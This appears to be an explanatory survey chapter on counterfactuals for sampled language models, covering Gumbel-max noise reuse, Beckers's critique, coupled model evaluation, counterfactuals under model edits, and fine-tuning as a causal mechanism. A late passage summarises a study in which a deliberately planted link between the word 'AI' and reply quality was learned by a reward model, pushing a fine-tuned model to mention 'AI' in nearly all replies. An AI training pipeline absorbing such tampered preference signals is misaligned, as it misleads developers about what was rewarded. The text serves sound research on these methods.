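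Averaged over the 4,000 edits, the answers that reused the noise were closer to the original for both models. This remained true with top-k and top-p sampling, despite the lack of a guarantee. Llama's answers stayed closer to the original than Ministral's, whether or not the noise was reused.

They also repeated the test on Llama with the cumulative sampler. Reusing the noise still kept the answers closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as with the Gumbel-max sampler. So some of the similarity comes from reusing the noise with either sampler, and the Gumbel-max sampler adds more. Because the Gumbel-max sampler is designed to favour the original token, these results do not show that its counterfactuals are more accurate. Each sampler gives the correct counterfactuals for a system that uses it.

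### A test for demographic bias

In the last experiment, Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias in how the models describe people. They asked each model for census data on 50 fictional people, and repeated the request three times with different seeds at a temperature of 0.8. Every entry listed the person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. The models did not always produce 50 people. After removing those with an income of zero, the researchers were left with 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

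They then changed each person's sex and measured the effect on income in two ways. For the total effect, they regenerated everything after the person's sex with the original noise. A man changed to a woman might then get a different occupation and, as a result, a different income. Occupation would be a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. For the direct effect, they kept occupation and all other attributes listed before income, and regenerated from income onward. Any change in income then has to come from the word for the person's sex itself.

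With Llama, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Chatzi and colleagues describe the direct and total effects as moderate. The total effect varied more from person to person.

The original data showed little sign of this, since the men and women that Llama generated had exactly the same median income. A median can stay the same while the rest of the distribution shifts. Confounding is also possible, because the network processes a person's age, and all the people listed earlier, before it assigns a sex. The men and women may therefore have differed in other ways that hid the effect.

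The average change in income does not depend on the sampler. If the researchers had rerun each edited entry many times with fresh noise, they would have found the same average, apart from sampling error. But the claim that most men would have had the same income or a lower one depends on the sampler, because it compares each man with his own counterpart. Another sampler could pair the incomes differently, so that more men gained and others lost more, without changing the average.

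Chatzi and colleagues scored education in Ministral's output from 1 for high school to 5 for a doctorate or a professional degree such as law or medicine. For every race, switching to at least one other race would have significantly changed the average score. American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders would have had more education on average if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would also have shifted from science and technology toward the humanities. Llama's output showed similar patterns.

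These are group averages and totals, so the same effects should appear under any sampler that draws tokens with the right probabilities. The main weakness is the small amount of data. Ministral's 158 people all come from three lists written in response to a single prompt, and they fall into six racial categories, so some of the groups are probably small. A different prompt or order of attributes could change the size of the effects.

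## The dispute over what a sampled model would have said

Anyone who can send prompts to a chatbot can measure how often it gives each reply. Beckers uses an abstract example with two prompts and two outputs to show that these rates may reveal little about a single occasion. For a concrete case, suppose a chatbot complies with a request in 30% of runs when the wording is blunt and in 60% when it is polite. A user worded the request bluntly and the chatbot complied. Would it have refused if he had been polite?

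In an SCM, the sampler's noise determines what the chatbot would say to each wording. That gives four possibilities, and here are two ways to distribute the probability among them:

| Reply to blunt wording | Reply to polite wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Refuses | 30% | 0% |
| Refuses | Complies | 60% | 30% |
| Refuses | Refuses | 10% | 40% |
| Complies | Complies | 0% | 30% |

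Both models give the right compliance rates, but the chatbot would certainly have refused the polite request under model A and certainly have complied under model B. Mixtures of the two models give every probability in between.

Beckers calls such probabilities "entirely unbounded", which is true here only because the two compliance rates add up to less than 100%. If the rates were 70% and 80%, the chatbot would refuse polite requests in 20% of runs, so the probability of a refusal for this user would be at most 2/7.

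### Three readings of a language model

Chatzi and colleagues get a definite answer by specifying the sampler. Beckers argues for a simpler method, which is to run the model on the other prompt. The chatbot might then have refused with probability 0.4, because that is how often it refuses polite requests, and its actual reply to the blunt one makes no difference. If x and y are the actual prompt and output, and x* and y* the imagined ones, this "simple semantics" states that

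P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*),

where P* is the counterfactual probability and P the ordinary one.

This method works with any commercial chatbot, but Beckers does not consider convenience a reason to accept it. Beckers starts from the premise that the right counterfactuals depend on what we take a language model to be.

On the literal reading, a sampled language model is a program on a deterministic computer, and its random numbers depend on a seed, which might be the time of day. The text it would have generated for a different prompt on Tuesday may therefore differ completely from the text it would have generated for that same prompt on Wednesday. Beckers considers this kind of detail irrelevant to what people want to know, and points out that computer scientists usually ignore how the computer produces random numbers when they interpret programs with random steps.

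The idealised reading leaves out the random number generator. The network gives a probability for each token, one token occurs, and nothing else determines which one. Beckers thinks this is what people mean when they call a language model probabilistic.

The Gumbel reading combines parts of the other two. It includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but also assumes that a developer can replace the sampler and still have the same language model. Beckers objects that its proponents justify this combination only by saying that counterfactual stability is useful.

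### Why a changed prompt gives a fresh draw

Beckers formalises the idealised reading with a nondeterministic causal model, which has a diagram without loops and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The model has no noise variables, so there is nothing for abduction to infer. Instead, a variable keeps its actual value in the imagined case if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them changes, the variable gets a new draw from its ordinary distribution.

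Suppose a gambler declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. If he had bet, he would have won, because his bet has no influence on the coin and the coin would still have landed heads.

The network takes the whole text so far as input at every step, so the prompt is a direct cause of every token in the reply. If the prompt changes, the model samples every token afresh. By Beckers's theorem, the counterfactual distribution is then the model's ordinary output distribution for the new prompt. Likewise, after an edit partway through a reply, the earlier tokens stay the same and the model samples the later ones afresh.

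For changes of prompt, Pearl's three levels then give the same number. The chatbot refuses 40% of the polite requests that users happen to send and 40% of those that an experimenter sends, and it would have refused our user with probability 0.4 if he had been polite. Beckers says these quantities have the same extension but different intensions, which means that their values agree but their meanings differ. Only the third concerns a reply to a request that nobody sent.

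The theorem depends on the network reading the entire text. In many models of decision-making, by contrast, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a changed beginning can lead back to a state that actually occurred, and what happened next would carry over to the changed case. The theorem also does not cover changes to the network's parameters.

The sampler's random numbers do not depend on the prompt, just as the gambler's coin does not depend on the bet. If we add them to the diagram as a variable, Beckers's own rule keeps them at their actual values, and the result is the counterfactual that Chatzi and colleagues compute. The theorem holds for a causal model that leaves the random numbers out, so it does not prove that reusing the noise is a mistake. The two sides disagree about whether to include the random numbers in the model, and that choice depends on the model's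 purpose.

### The case for reusing the noise

A question about one particular reply normally holds the circumstances of that occasion fixed, including the random numbers, just as the medical example held the patient's age fixed. If the chatbot's decision is a single draw from a Gumbel-max sampler, it would certainly have complied with the polite request, because compliance became more probable and refusal less probable.

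This answer is exact if the system uses a Gumbel-max sampler, and many systems may. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that PyTorch's default sampler for choosing among categories already implements Gumbel-max. An operator who uses it only needs to save the state of the random number generator.

The simple semantics has an awkward consequence when changing the prompt does not affect the probabilities. In one of Beckers's examples, a model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability whatever the prompt. Suppose it picked output 1. According to the simple semantics, a different prompt would have led to a different output with probability 0.999. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would still have picked output 1.

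Beckers replies that the Gumbel-max sampler does more than enforce stability. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one occurs. Under another prompt, their probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability permits either of the outer outputs, and a fresh run would produce them in the ratio 40 to 60. The Gumbel-max sampler gives 35 to 65 because both outputs lost the first draw, which rules out the highest noise values, and the less probable output depends more on those values to win. Beckers considers this shift unjustified by anything we learn from the actual output. The objection is fair if the Gumbel noise is a modelling assumption, but if the sampler really uses Gumbel noise, the actual output is evidence about the noise values.

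Beckers can impose stability without any noise by excluding the outputs that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, but the results then no longer match the model's average behaviour. In the chatbot example, the 30% of users whose blunt requests succeeded would all have succeeded with polite ones. For the other 70%, stability excludes nothing, so they would have succeeded with probability 0.6. The overall success rate would be 72%, although the chatbot complies with only 60% of polite requests. With a Gumbel-max sampler, the refused users would have succeeded with probability 3/7, which makes the overall rate 60%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* treats matching the model's average behaviour as a requirement for any well-defined method. The simple semantics also meets this requirement without the stability restriction.

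### Explaining an output

A counterfactual explanation of an output is a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. Beckers argues that stability makes such explanations unnecessarily hard to find, because it favours outputs close to the original. For this purpose, Beckers proposes instead keeping only outputs that differ greatly from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, and are at least as probable under the new prompt as the original was under the old one. Beckers has not yet tested this proposal.

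Fresh runs carry the opposite risk. In the example with 1,000 equally probable outputs, any edit to the prompt would seem to explain the output. Comparing rates over many runs avoids this problem, as it did with the two wordings of the Great Wall question. The chatbot refuses 70% of blunt requests and 40% of polite ones, so politeness makes refusal less likely, even though any one polite request may well be refused. These rates are enough to explain what the model tends to do, without either theory of counterfactuals.

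Sometimes the goal is to keep the new text close to the original. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show students improved versions of their own writing. Students wrote the originals, so there was no sampling noise to recover. The researchers had a language model process each text and, for each token, drew noise values that would have made a Gumbel-max sampler choose that token. They then reused this noise with a prompt that specified a different score. Multiplying the noise by a larger number keeps the new text closer to the original.

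On summaries by school pupils, the agreement between the requested score and an automatic grader's score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. A rival method that replaced selected words stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.50 against 0.39, but its agreement was 0.10. Some of the first method's advantage in agreement comes from additional training on scored writing. That method fits Beckers's description of noise reuse as a preference for closeness, since its noise does not correspond to anything that happened when the pupil wrote.

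### Comparing two models

Suppose a developer compares two identical copies of a model without knowing that they are identical. If each copy uses separate random numbers, one may answer a question correctly while the other gets it wrong, and the developer needs many answers to establish that they are equally good. Corvelo Benz and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same random numbers for both models, a method they call coupled generation.

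If one model answers a true-or-false question correctly in 60% of runs and another in 70%, the variance of the difference between their scores (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 with separate noise. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the worse one is, so their scores differ in only 10% of runs and the variance is 0.09. The average difference is 0.1 in both cases, but with shared noise the developer needs only a fifth as many runs to estimate it equally well.

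In tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Their proofs guarantee a reduction only for single-token answers and, when there are more than two possible answers, only if the models are similar. The models must also share a vocabulary.

Beckers accepts this use of shared noise. Using it this way requires no view about what a model would have generated, because the quantity of interest is an average that both methods estimate correctly.

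When a judge instead compares two replies and picks the better one, sharing the noise can change a model's win rate, because that rate depends on which of its replies are paired with which of its rival's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, with more than two models, even the ranking can change, and that more data will not remove the disagreement. They suggest that a model's apparent advantage under separate noise may not be genuine. But users of two separate chatbots receive replies generated with separate noise, so the usual win rate correctly describes how often they would prefer one to the other. The coupled rate describes how the models compare when both sample with the same noise.

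### Assigning blame for one event

Blame often depends on whether a particular harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the chatbot's compliance with the blunt request caused some damage, and an investigator asks whether a polite request would have prevented it. With the saved noise and the sampler's code, she can replay the run with a polite request and get a yes or a no. The simple semantics gives a probability of 0.4 for every user in the same position, whatever the random numbers were. That probability is still relevant to blame, because it describes the risk the developer accepted before anyone typed a request.

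The task is harder if the model acts on something outside the computer. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile phone base station from an operator's written instruction and then reports on the network's performance. An operator who gets a poor result may wonder whether the instruction or the radio conditions were to blame. The agent's noise is on record but the network's is not, so the researchers inferred the network's noise from the measured performance, using a neural network trained on a simplified simulator. They then replayed the episode with a different instruction.

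In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged whether the report from this replay or from a fresh run of the whole system came closer to the true counterfactual. It chose the replay in 92 cases and the fresh run in 8, and never chose a fresh run in the simplified simulator. The replay's error in predicting data rates was also roughly half the fresh run's.

These results do not settle the dispute with Beckers, because Farzaneh and colleagues defined the true counterfactual as a rerun with the same random seed, which was possible because their "real" network was a detailed simulation. The test does show that the inferred noise was accurate enough to be useful. Because the inferred noise is uncertain, they also developed a method that produces a set of possible reports. They calibrated it on earlier cases so that the set contains at least one good approximation with a chosen probability. Nobody could obtain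 such calibration cases from a physical network, because the same radio conditions cannot be repeated.

### Counterfactuals about what an action means

Even an exact replay of the noise can give an odd answer when the same token means different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a text adventure in which the player's character meets a bear and a language model chooses option 2, which is to hide. Suppose the character had met a lion instead, and option 2 was to face the animal while options 1 and 3 were cautious. Token-level methods always favour the observed token, so they would keep "2" even though it is no longer a cautious choice.

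The proposed method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, which depends on both the action and the situation. Here it has two values, cautious and courageous. The procedure has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, ignoring the token.
2. Use that noise to find the probability of each meaning in the new situation.
3. Choose an action with the resulting meaning, in proportion to the probabilities that the language model gives to such actions.

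Suppose the model faces the bear with probability 0.4 and hides or runs with probability 0.3 each. It faces the lion with probability 0.6 and hides or runs with probability 0.2 each. The probability of caution (hiding or running) therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If stability applies to the meaning, a model that was cautious with the bear would be cautious with the lion with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

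| Option with the lion | Fresh run | Token-level counterfactual | Abstract counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 (faces the lion) | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 (cautious) | 20% | 0% | 33% |

For this to work, the noise in step 1 must include both the random choice of action and the step from action to meaning. The paper's verbal description includes both, but its equations resample the action. If the situation and action fully determine the meaning, as they do here, those equations give the same result as a fresh run.

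The method needs only samples from the language model, so it also works with commercial systems. The categories can come from an expert or from another language model that sorts the outputs by topic.

The researchers illustrated the method on scenes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures annotated for behaviour such as physical harm. They then tested it on two kinds of free text. In one test, they altered the internal workings of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to make its biographies of men more like those of women. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt and tracked the emotion the continuation expressed. The table shows how often the most probable profession or emotion differed from the original. The categories came from human-labelled data.

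| Test | Token-level | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |

The abstract method still did better than the token-level method when another language model chose the categories, but its rates rose to between 12% and 41%. In one biography, the token-level method turned a journalist into an attorney, while the abstract method kept her a journalist. The abstract method's altered biographies used feminine pronouns about as often as the token-level method's, so preserving the profession did not undo the change of gender.

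The method is designed to preserve the category, so a low rate of change shows that it works as designed, not that the counterfactuals are correct. The paper treats a change from journalist to attorney as an unwanted side effect, but someone looking for gender bias would want to know that changing a person's gender also changes her job. Preserving the profession can hide this because, as in the census experiment, holding occupation fixed leaves only the direct effect.

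If the model's probabilities are known, they already describe its tendency to be cautious, so the choice to hide from the bear reveals nothing more about that tendency. The choice was partly luck, and a replay with the same noise could end with the character facing the lion. The abstract counterfactual makes more sense when the language model plays a simulated person who is supposed to have stable traits, because hiding from the bear is then evidence about that person's character.

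## The same text under a changed model

Chatzi and colleagues edited the text and kept the network fixed. Often a developer has changed the network instead, and wants to know how a text that the old version wrote would have turned out under the new one. She can't find out by running the new version on the same prompt, because fresh random numbers could change the text even if the two versions were identical.

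*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* handles this by making the parameters part of the SCM. At step t the mechanisms are:

Hₜ = f(θ, W₁, …, Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ = the token w with the largest Hₜ(w) + Uₜ(w)

Here θ is the model's parameters, Hₜ(w) is the network's score for token w (its log-probability, up to a constant), and Uₜ(w) is Gumbel noise. Retraining the model is an intervention on θ. Altering the network's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its scores) while leaving θ unchanged amounts to replacing f. In both cases, the counterfactual text is generated with the same values of Uₜ(w) as the original.

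### Inferring the noise behind one token

Usually nobody has saved those noise values. The paper's method for recovering them, hindsight Gumbel sampling, samples from the values that would have produced the observed text, in proportion to how likely they were.

Suppose a text begins "The Louvre is in" and continues with "Paris", and the old network gave Paris a probability of 0.7, Rome 0.2 and London 0.1. We can again picture the sampler as a set of alarms, one for each token, with these probabilities as their rates. The first alarm to go off determines the token.

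1. Draw the time of the first alarm. The rates sum to 1, so this time has an exponential distribution with rate 1, whichever alarm it is. Say the draw is 0.5. The text contains "Paris", so this was the Paris alarm.
2. Draw the other times, which must be later. An alarm that has been silent until 0.5 is no closer to going off than it was at the start, so Rome's remaining wait is exponential with rate 0.2 and London's with rate 0.1. Say these waits are 2.5 and 7.5, which puts the alarms at 3 and 8.
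3. Convert the times to noise. A token's sum of log-probability and noise is minus the logarithm of its alarm time, so subtracting the log-probability leaves the noise.

Now suppose an edit to the network changes the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Token | Old probability | Alarm time | Inferred noise | New probability | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
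| Rome | 0.2 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| London | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.1 | −2.08 |

With this noise, the edited network would have written "Rome". Other noise draws consistent with "Paris" can give other tokens. Over many such draws, the counterfactual token is Rome 53% of the time, Paris 43% and London 4%. A fresh run of the edited network would give Rome 60% of the time, Paris 30% and London 10%, so "Paris" is more likely in the counterfactual because the original network wrote it.

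For a longer text, the algorithm repeats these steps at every token, using the original text up to that token as context. It then generates a new text with the changed network and the inferred noise, switching to fresh noise if the new text runs past the end of the original. With the inferred noise, the unchanged network would reproduce the original exactly, so any difference before the fresh noise begins comes from the change to the network.

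McNichols and colleagues use a shortcut that avoids summing over the whole vocabulary. It also guarantees that the observed token wins, but draws the noise from a different distribution. With two equally probable tokens, for example, the shortcut never gives the winner negative noise, although it should in about 14% of cases. The result is therefore not an exact counterfactual, though this hardly matters to a teacher who wants a revised essay that resembles the original.

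### Side effects on unrelated text

The researchers behind hindsight Gumbel sampling used it to check whether common ways of modifying a model also affect text that has nothing to do with the modification. They tested three techniques on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B:

- MEMIT, which edits a fact by making small changes to the parameters. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Both were on GPT-2 XL, because the researchers could not get the edits to work on Llama.
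- Steering, which alters internal representations while the model generates text. One version was meant to make Llama more truthful. The other, on both models, shifted the representations of men's biographies toward those of women's.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Here they compared Llama 3 8B with Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

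For each modification, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had it continue each by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and generated the counterfactual with the modified model. Few of the sentences related to museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged.

MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% after adjusting for length. The other techniques changed the text more. The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each modified model, which give a rough idea of the difference:

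| Modification | Model | Texts that changed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT-2 XL | 1 |
| MEMIT, koalas | GPT-2 XL | 1 |
| Steering, gender | GPT-2 XL | 5 |
| Steering, gender | Llama 3 8B | 5 |
| Steering, honesty | Llama 3 8B | 5 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | 5 |

The koala edit changed only one text, which was about the range of another species, *Naarda plenirena*. The range given in the text changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. The edit to one animal's habitat seems to have spread to another's, though a single example could be a coincidence.

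Instruction tuning is supposed to alter a model's behaviour broadly, so changes in its text should be expected and aren't necessarily damage. Edit distance also measures how much the wording changes, regardless of whether the text becomes more or less accurate. For example, the original Llama called Richard Joseph Grosh a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the instruction-tuned version called him a politician. Both descriptions were wrong, since he was an academic.

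The figures also depend on the length of the text. Suppose a modification changes the chosen token at 2% of steps while the two texts still match. About 60% of 25-token continuations would then be unchanged, but only 2% of 200-token ones. Since the texts tend to diverge after the first changed token, even a slight modification could change most of a long answer.

### Moving the Louvre to Rome

The researchers also looked at text that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They collected 75 sentences in which the original GPT-2 XL mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and generated a counterfactual for each. The paper prints five of the pairs, and Paris became Rome in all five.

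A counterfactual that kept "Paris" would not by itself show that the edit had failed, because the inferred noise favours the original token. Three of the 13 prompts also already contained "Paris" (for example, "Paris is home to museums such as"), and the edited model could not remove it from the prompt.

Other details often changed along with the city. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The paper treats such changes as either side effects of the edit or results of associations the model already had between places and other facts.

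The edit can affect the founder's name directly, through the new parameters, or indirectly, because the network is now continuing a sentence that contains "Rome". A further experiment could isolate the indirect effect by keeping the original parameters, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the text, and regenerating the rest with the same noise. If the pope still appeared, the change to "Rome" would be enough to produce him, without the new parameters.

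### Two models, one source of noise

Corvelo Benz and colleagues' coupled generation also holds the noise fixed while the network changes, but here the two networks are rival models that a developer wants to compare. Their SCM represents the choice of model as a variable M, and they compare do(M = m) with do(M = m′) for the same prompt and noise. Giving both models the same random seed is enough to keep the noise the same, since both start generating at the same point and there is no pasted text to misalign the random draws.

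Let R and R′ be the two models' scores on a prompt. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that

variance of the difference with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance is between the scores with shared noise. Take the two models that answer a true-or-false question correctly in 60% and 70% of runs. With a stable sampler, both are right in 60% of runs, compared with 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% if their successes were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.18, and twice that is exactly the drop in variance from 0.45 to 0.09.

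Sharing noise helps less with long answers, because the two models are less likely to write identical ones. Suppose each model solves a problem in 60% of runs, and shared noise leads them to write identical solutions half of the time. When their solutions differ, suppose they succeed independently, still at 60%. The variance of the difference between their results is 0.48 with separate noise and 0.24 with shared noise, so the developer needs half as many runs for the same precision. If only 5% of solutions were identical, she would need only 5% fewer runs.

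In experiments by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, sharing noise between models saved more samples when the models were more alike. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, a comparison of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters was equally accurate with 40% fewer samples. Savings reached 75% for models that were more alike. On mathematics and programming problems, shared noise also helped with similar pairs, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy that stores each parameter in 8 bits. Less similar pairs needed as many samples as without shared noise.

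For one-token answers, a developer who can see the models' probabilities can calculate the average difference exactly and with even less computation, because no sampling is needed. The paper acknowledges this for questions with two options. Shared noise is therefore most useful for longer answers from closely related models, such as successive versions of a model in development.

### How a ranking can change

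Evaluation is more complicated when a judge compares two replies and the developer ranks models by how often they win. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two equally common prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. A model wins a comparison if it gives the good answer and the other gives the bad one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers to prompt 1 | 40% | 48% | 50% |
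| Good answers to prompt 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average win rate, separate noise | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with separate noise but first with shared noise. On prompt 1, for instance, it beats model 3 in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons with separate noise. It never beats model 3 on that prompt with shared noise and a stable sampler, because model 3 gives the good answer whenever model 1 does.

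Model 1 also gives the most good answers overall (70%, against 69% for model 2 and 69.5% for model 3), which seems to favour shared noise. But the reversal depends on counting only wins. In each pairing, the gap between a model's wins and losses is the same under both methods, so counting a tie as half a win would put model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last with either kind of noise. This works because there are only two possible answers. If replies can have many levels of quality, the gap can depend on how the noise pairs the replies.

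In practice the effect was smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had six Llama models answer 500 questions from real chatbot users, with ten seeds each, and asked GPT-4o to pick the better reply or declare a tie. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy shared first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the full model alone ranked first. The other four models kept their positions. The margins of error were the same size under both methods, so the ranking changed because the gap grew, not because the estimates became more precise. The two models also tied 24% more often in direct comparisons with shared noise, which is expected if shared noise made their replies more alike.

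### What two models must have in common

Two models need a shared vocabulary to share noise, because each noise value belongs to a particular token. If one model has a single token for "Louvre" and another splits the word into two, there is no natural way to match their noise. Small mismatches are manageable. One version of Mistral has 768 control tokens that its predecessors lack, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave those tokens a probability of zero in the older models. For unrelated models, they suggest converting both to models that generate one character at a time. But the conversion relies on approximations that could change which model performs better.

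The counterfactual text also depends on the choice of sampler. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* justifies Gumbel noise with a result from the psychology of choice. In 1927 Louis Thurstone modelled a decision as adding random noise to each option's fixed score and choosing the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each, only Gumbel noise gives every token the right probability. But a sampler doesn't have to add noise to scores, and the paper acknowledges that other samplers can also satisfy counterfactual stability and give different counterfactuals.

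The sampler therefore affects how large an edit's side effects appear to be. In the one-token example, the old and new networks would choose different tokens in 66% of runs with separate noise and in 43% with a shared Gumbel-max sampler. The lowest figure possible with any sampler is 40%, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. That minimum depends only on the two networks, so a developer can calculate it at each token of an existing text to measure an edit without choosing a sampler.

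## Fine-tuning and reward as causes of the model

Retraining a model is an intervention on its parameters, θ, but θ also has causes of its own. For an assistant that learns from human preferences, they add three mechanisms to the SCM:

C = f_C(θ_ref, raters, U_C)

R = f_R(C, U_R)

θ = f_θ(θ_ref, R, prompts, algorithm, U_θ)

C is the set of comparisons, R is the reward model, and θ_ref is the reference model's parameters. The noise variable U_θ is the training seed, which determines the order of the prompts and the random numbers used to sample responses during training. The trained parameters θ enter the mechanism of every token the assistant writes, so a change to the comparisons can affect every user's conversations, whereas a user's prompt can affect only their own conversation.

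Developers often have people compare the reference model's own responses, so the reference model appears in two of these mechanisms and affects θ both as the starting point of training and through the comparisons. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that the effect through the comparisons can be large. They built a model whose better replies tended to mention "AI" and whose worse replies did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, preferred the better replies, and the reward model learned to favour both quality and the word "AI". After reinforcement learning, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

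Given pairs of replies with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. Because the researchers deliberately linked the word to quality, the experiment does not show how often such links arise by accident.

The graph has no loop, even though a model's outputs help determine its later parameters, because the reference model generates the responses before the new parameters exist. If the developer repeats the process, each round has its own copy of the variables.

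### Changing an output and changing its mechanism

If a moderator replaces the assistant's false answer about the Great Wall with a correction, the rest of the conversation may change, but the next user who asks could still get the false answer. A developer who retrains the assistant to correct the myth changes what it tends to tell all users.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) formalises this distinction with mechanised SCMs, which contain two kinds of variable. Object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as prompts and replies. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on the other object-level variables. The arrows between object-level variables must not form loops, but those between mechanism variables may. In a language model, the mechanism variables of all the tokens contain the same θ, so retraining changes them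 together.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that has learned this goes right and finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left on a single trial, which is an object-level intervention, the mouse cannot know and still goes right. If she puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials from then on, she changes a mechanism, and with enough practice the mouse learns to go left. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's choice.

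Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to define an agent, roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, the process of reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the trained model generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

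The qualification "generally" is important for language models because a network with fixed parameters can still adapt to new causal links, as the one in Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable task did. A deployed language model may likewise adapt to consequences described in its prompt, but it cannot adapt to a change that has no effect on the prompt.

### What ideal fine-tuning would produce

How much does a change in reward change the model? For the standard form of reinforcement learning with a penalty, there is an exact answer in the ideal case. For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, r(y) the reward, and π(y) the probability after fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

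J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution:

1. Combine the two sums. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective equals β Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].
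2. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. These values sum to 1, so π* is a probability distribution.
3. Substitute π* into the objective, which becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*), where the last term is the divergence of π from π*.

Training cannot change Z, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. The ideal result is therefore

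π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The last column shows the result if the reward for C is 1 instead of 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | New probability | New probability if C's reward is 1 |
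|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Lowering C's reward makes B more likely, although B's reward has not changed. The odds of B against A stay at about 1.6 to 1, because they depend only on the rewards and reference probabilities of those two responses. Adding the same amount to all three rewards would not change the probabilities, so it does not matter that comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model determine only the differences between scores.

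*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], is the same for every response. In the example it is 1.03 for all three responses, so moving a little probability from one to another would not improve the objective.

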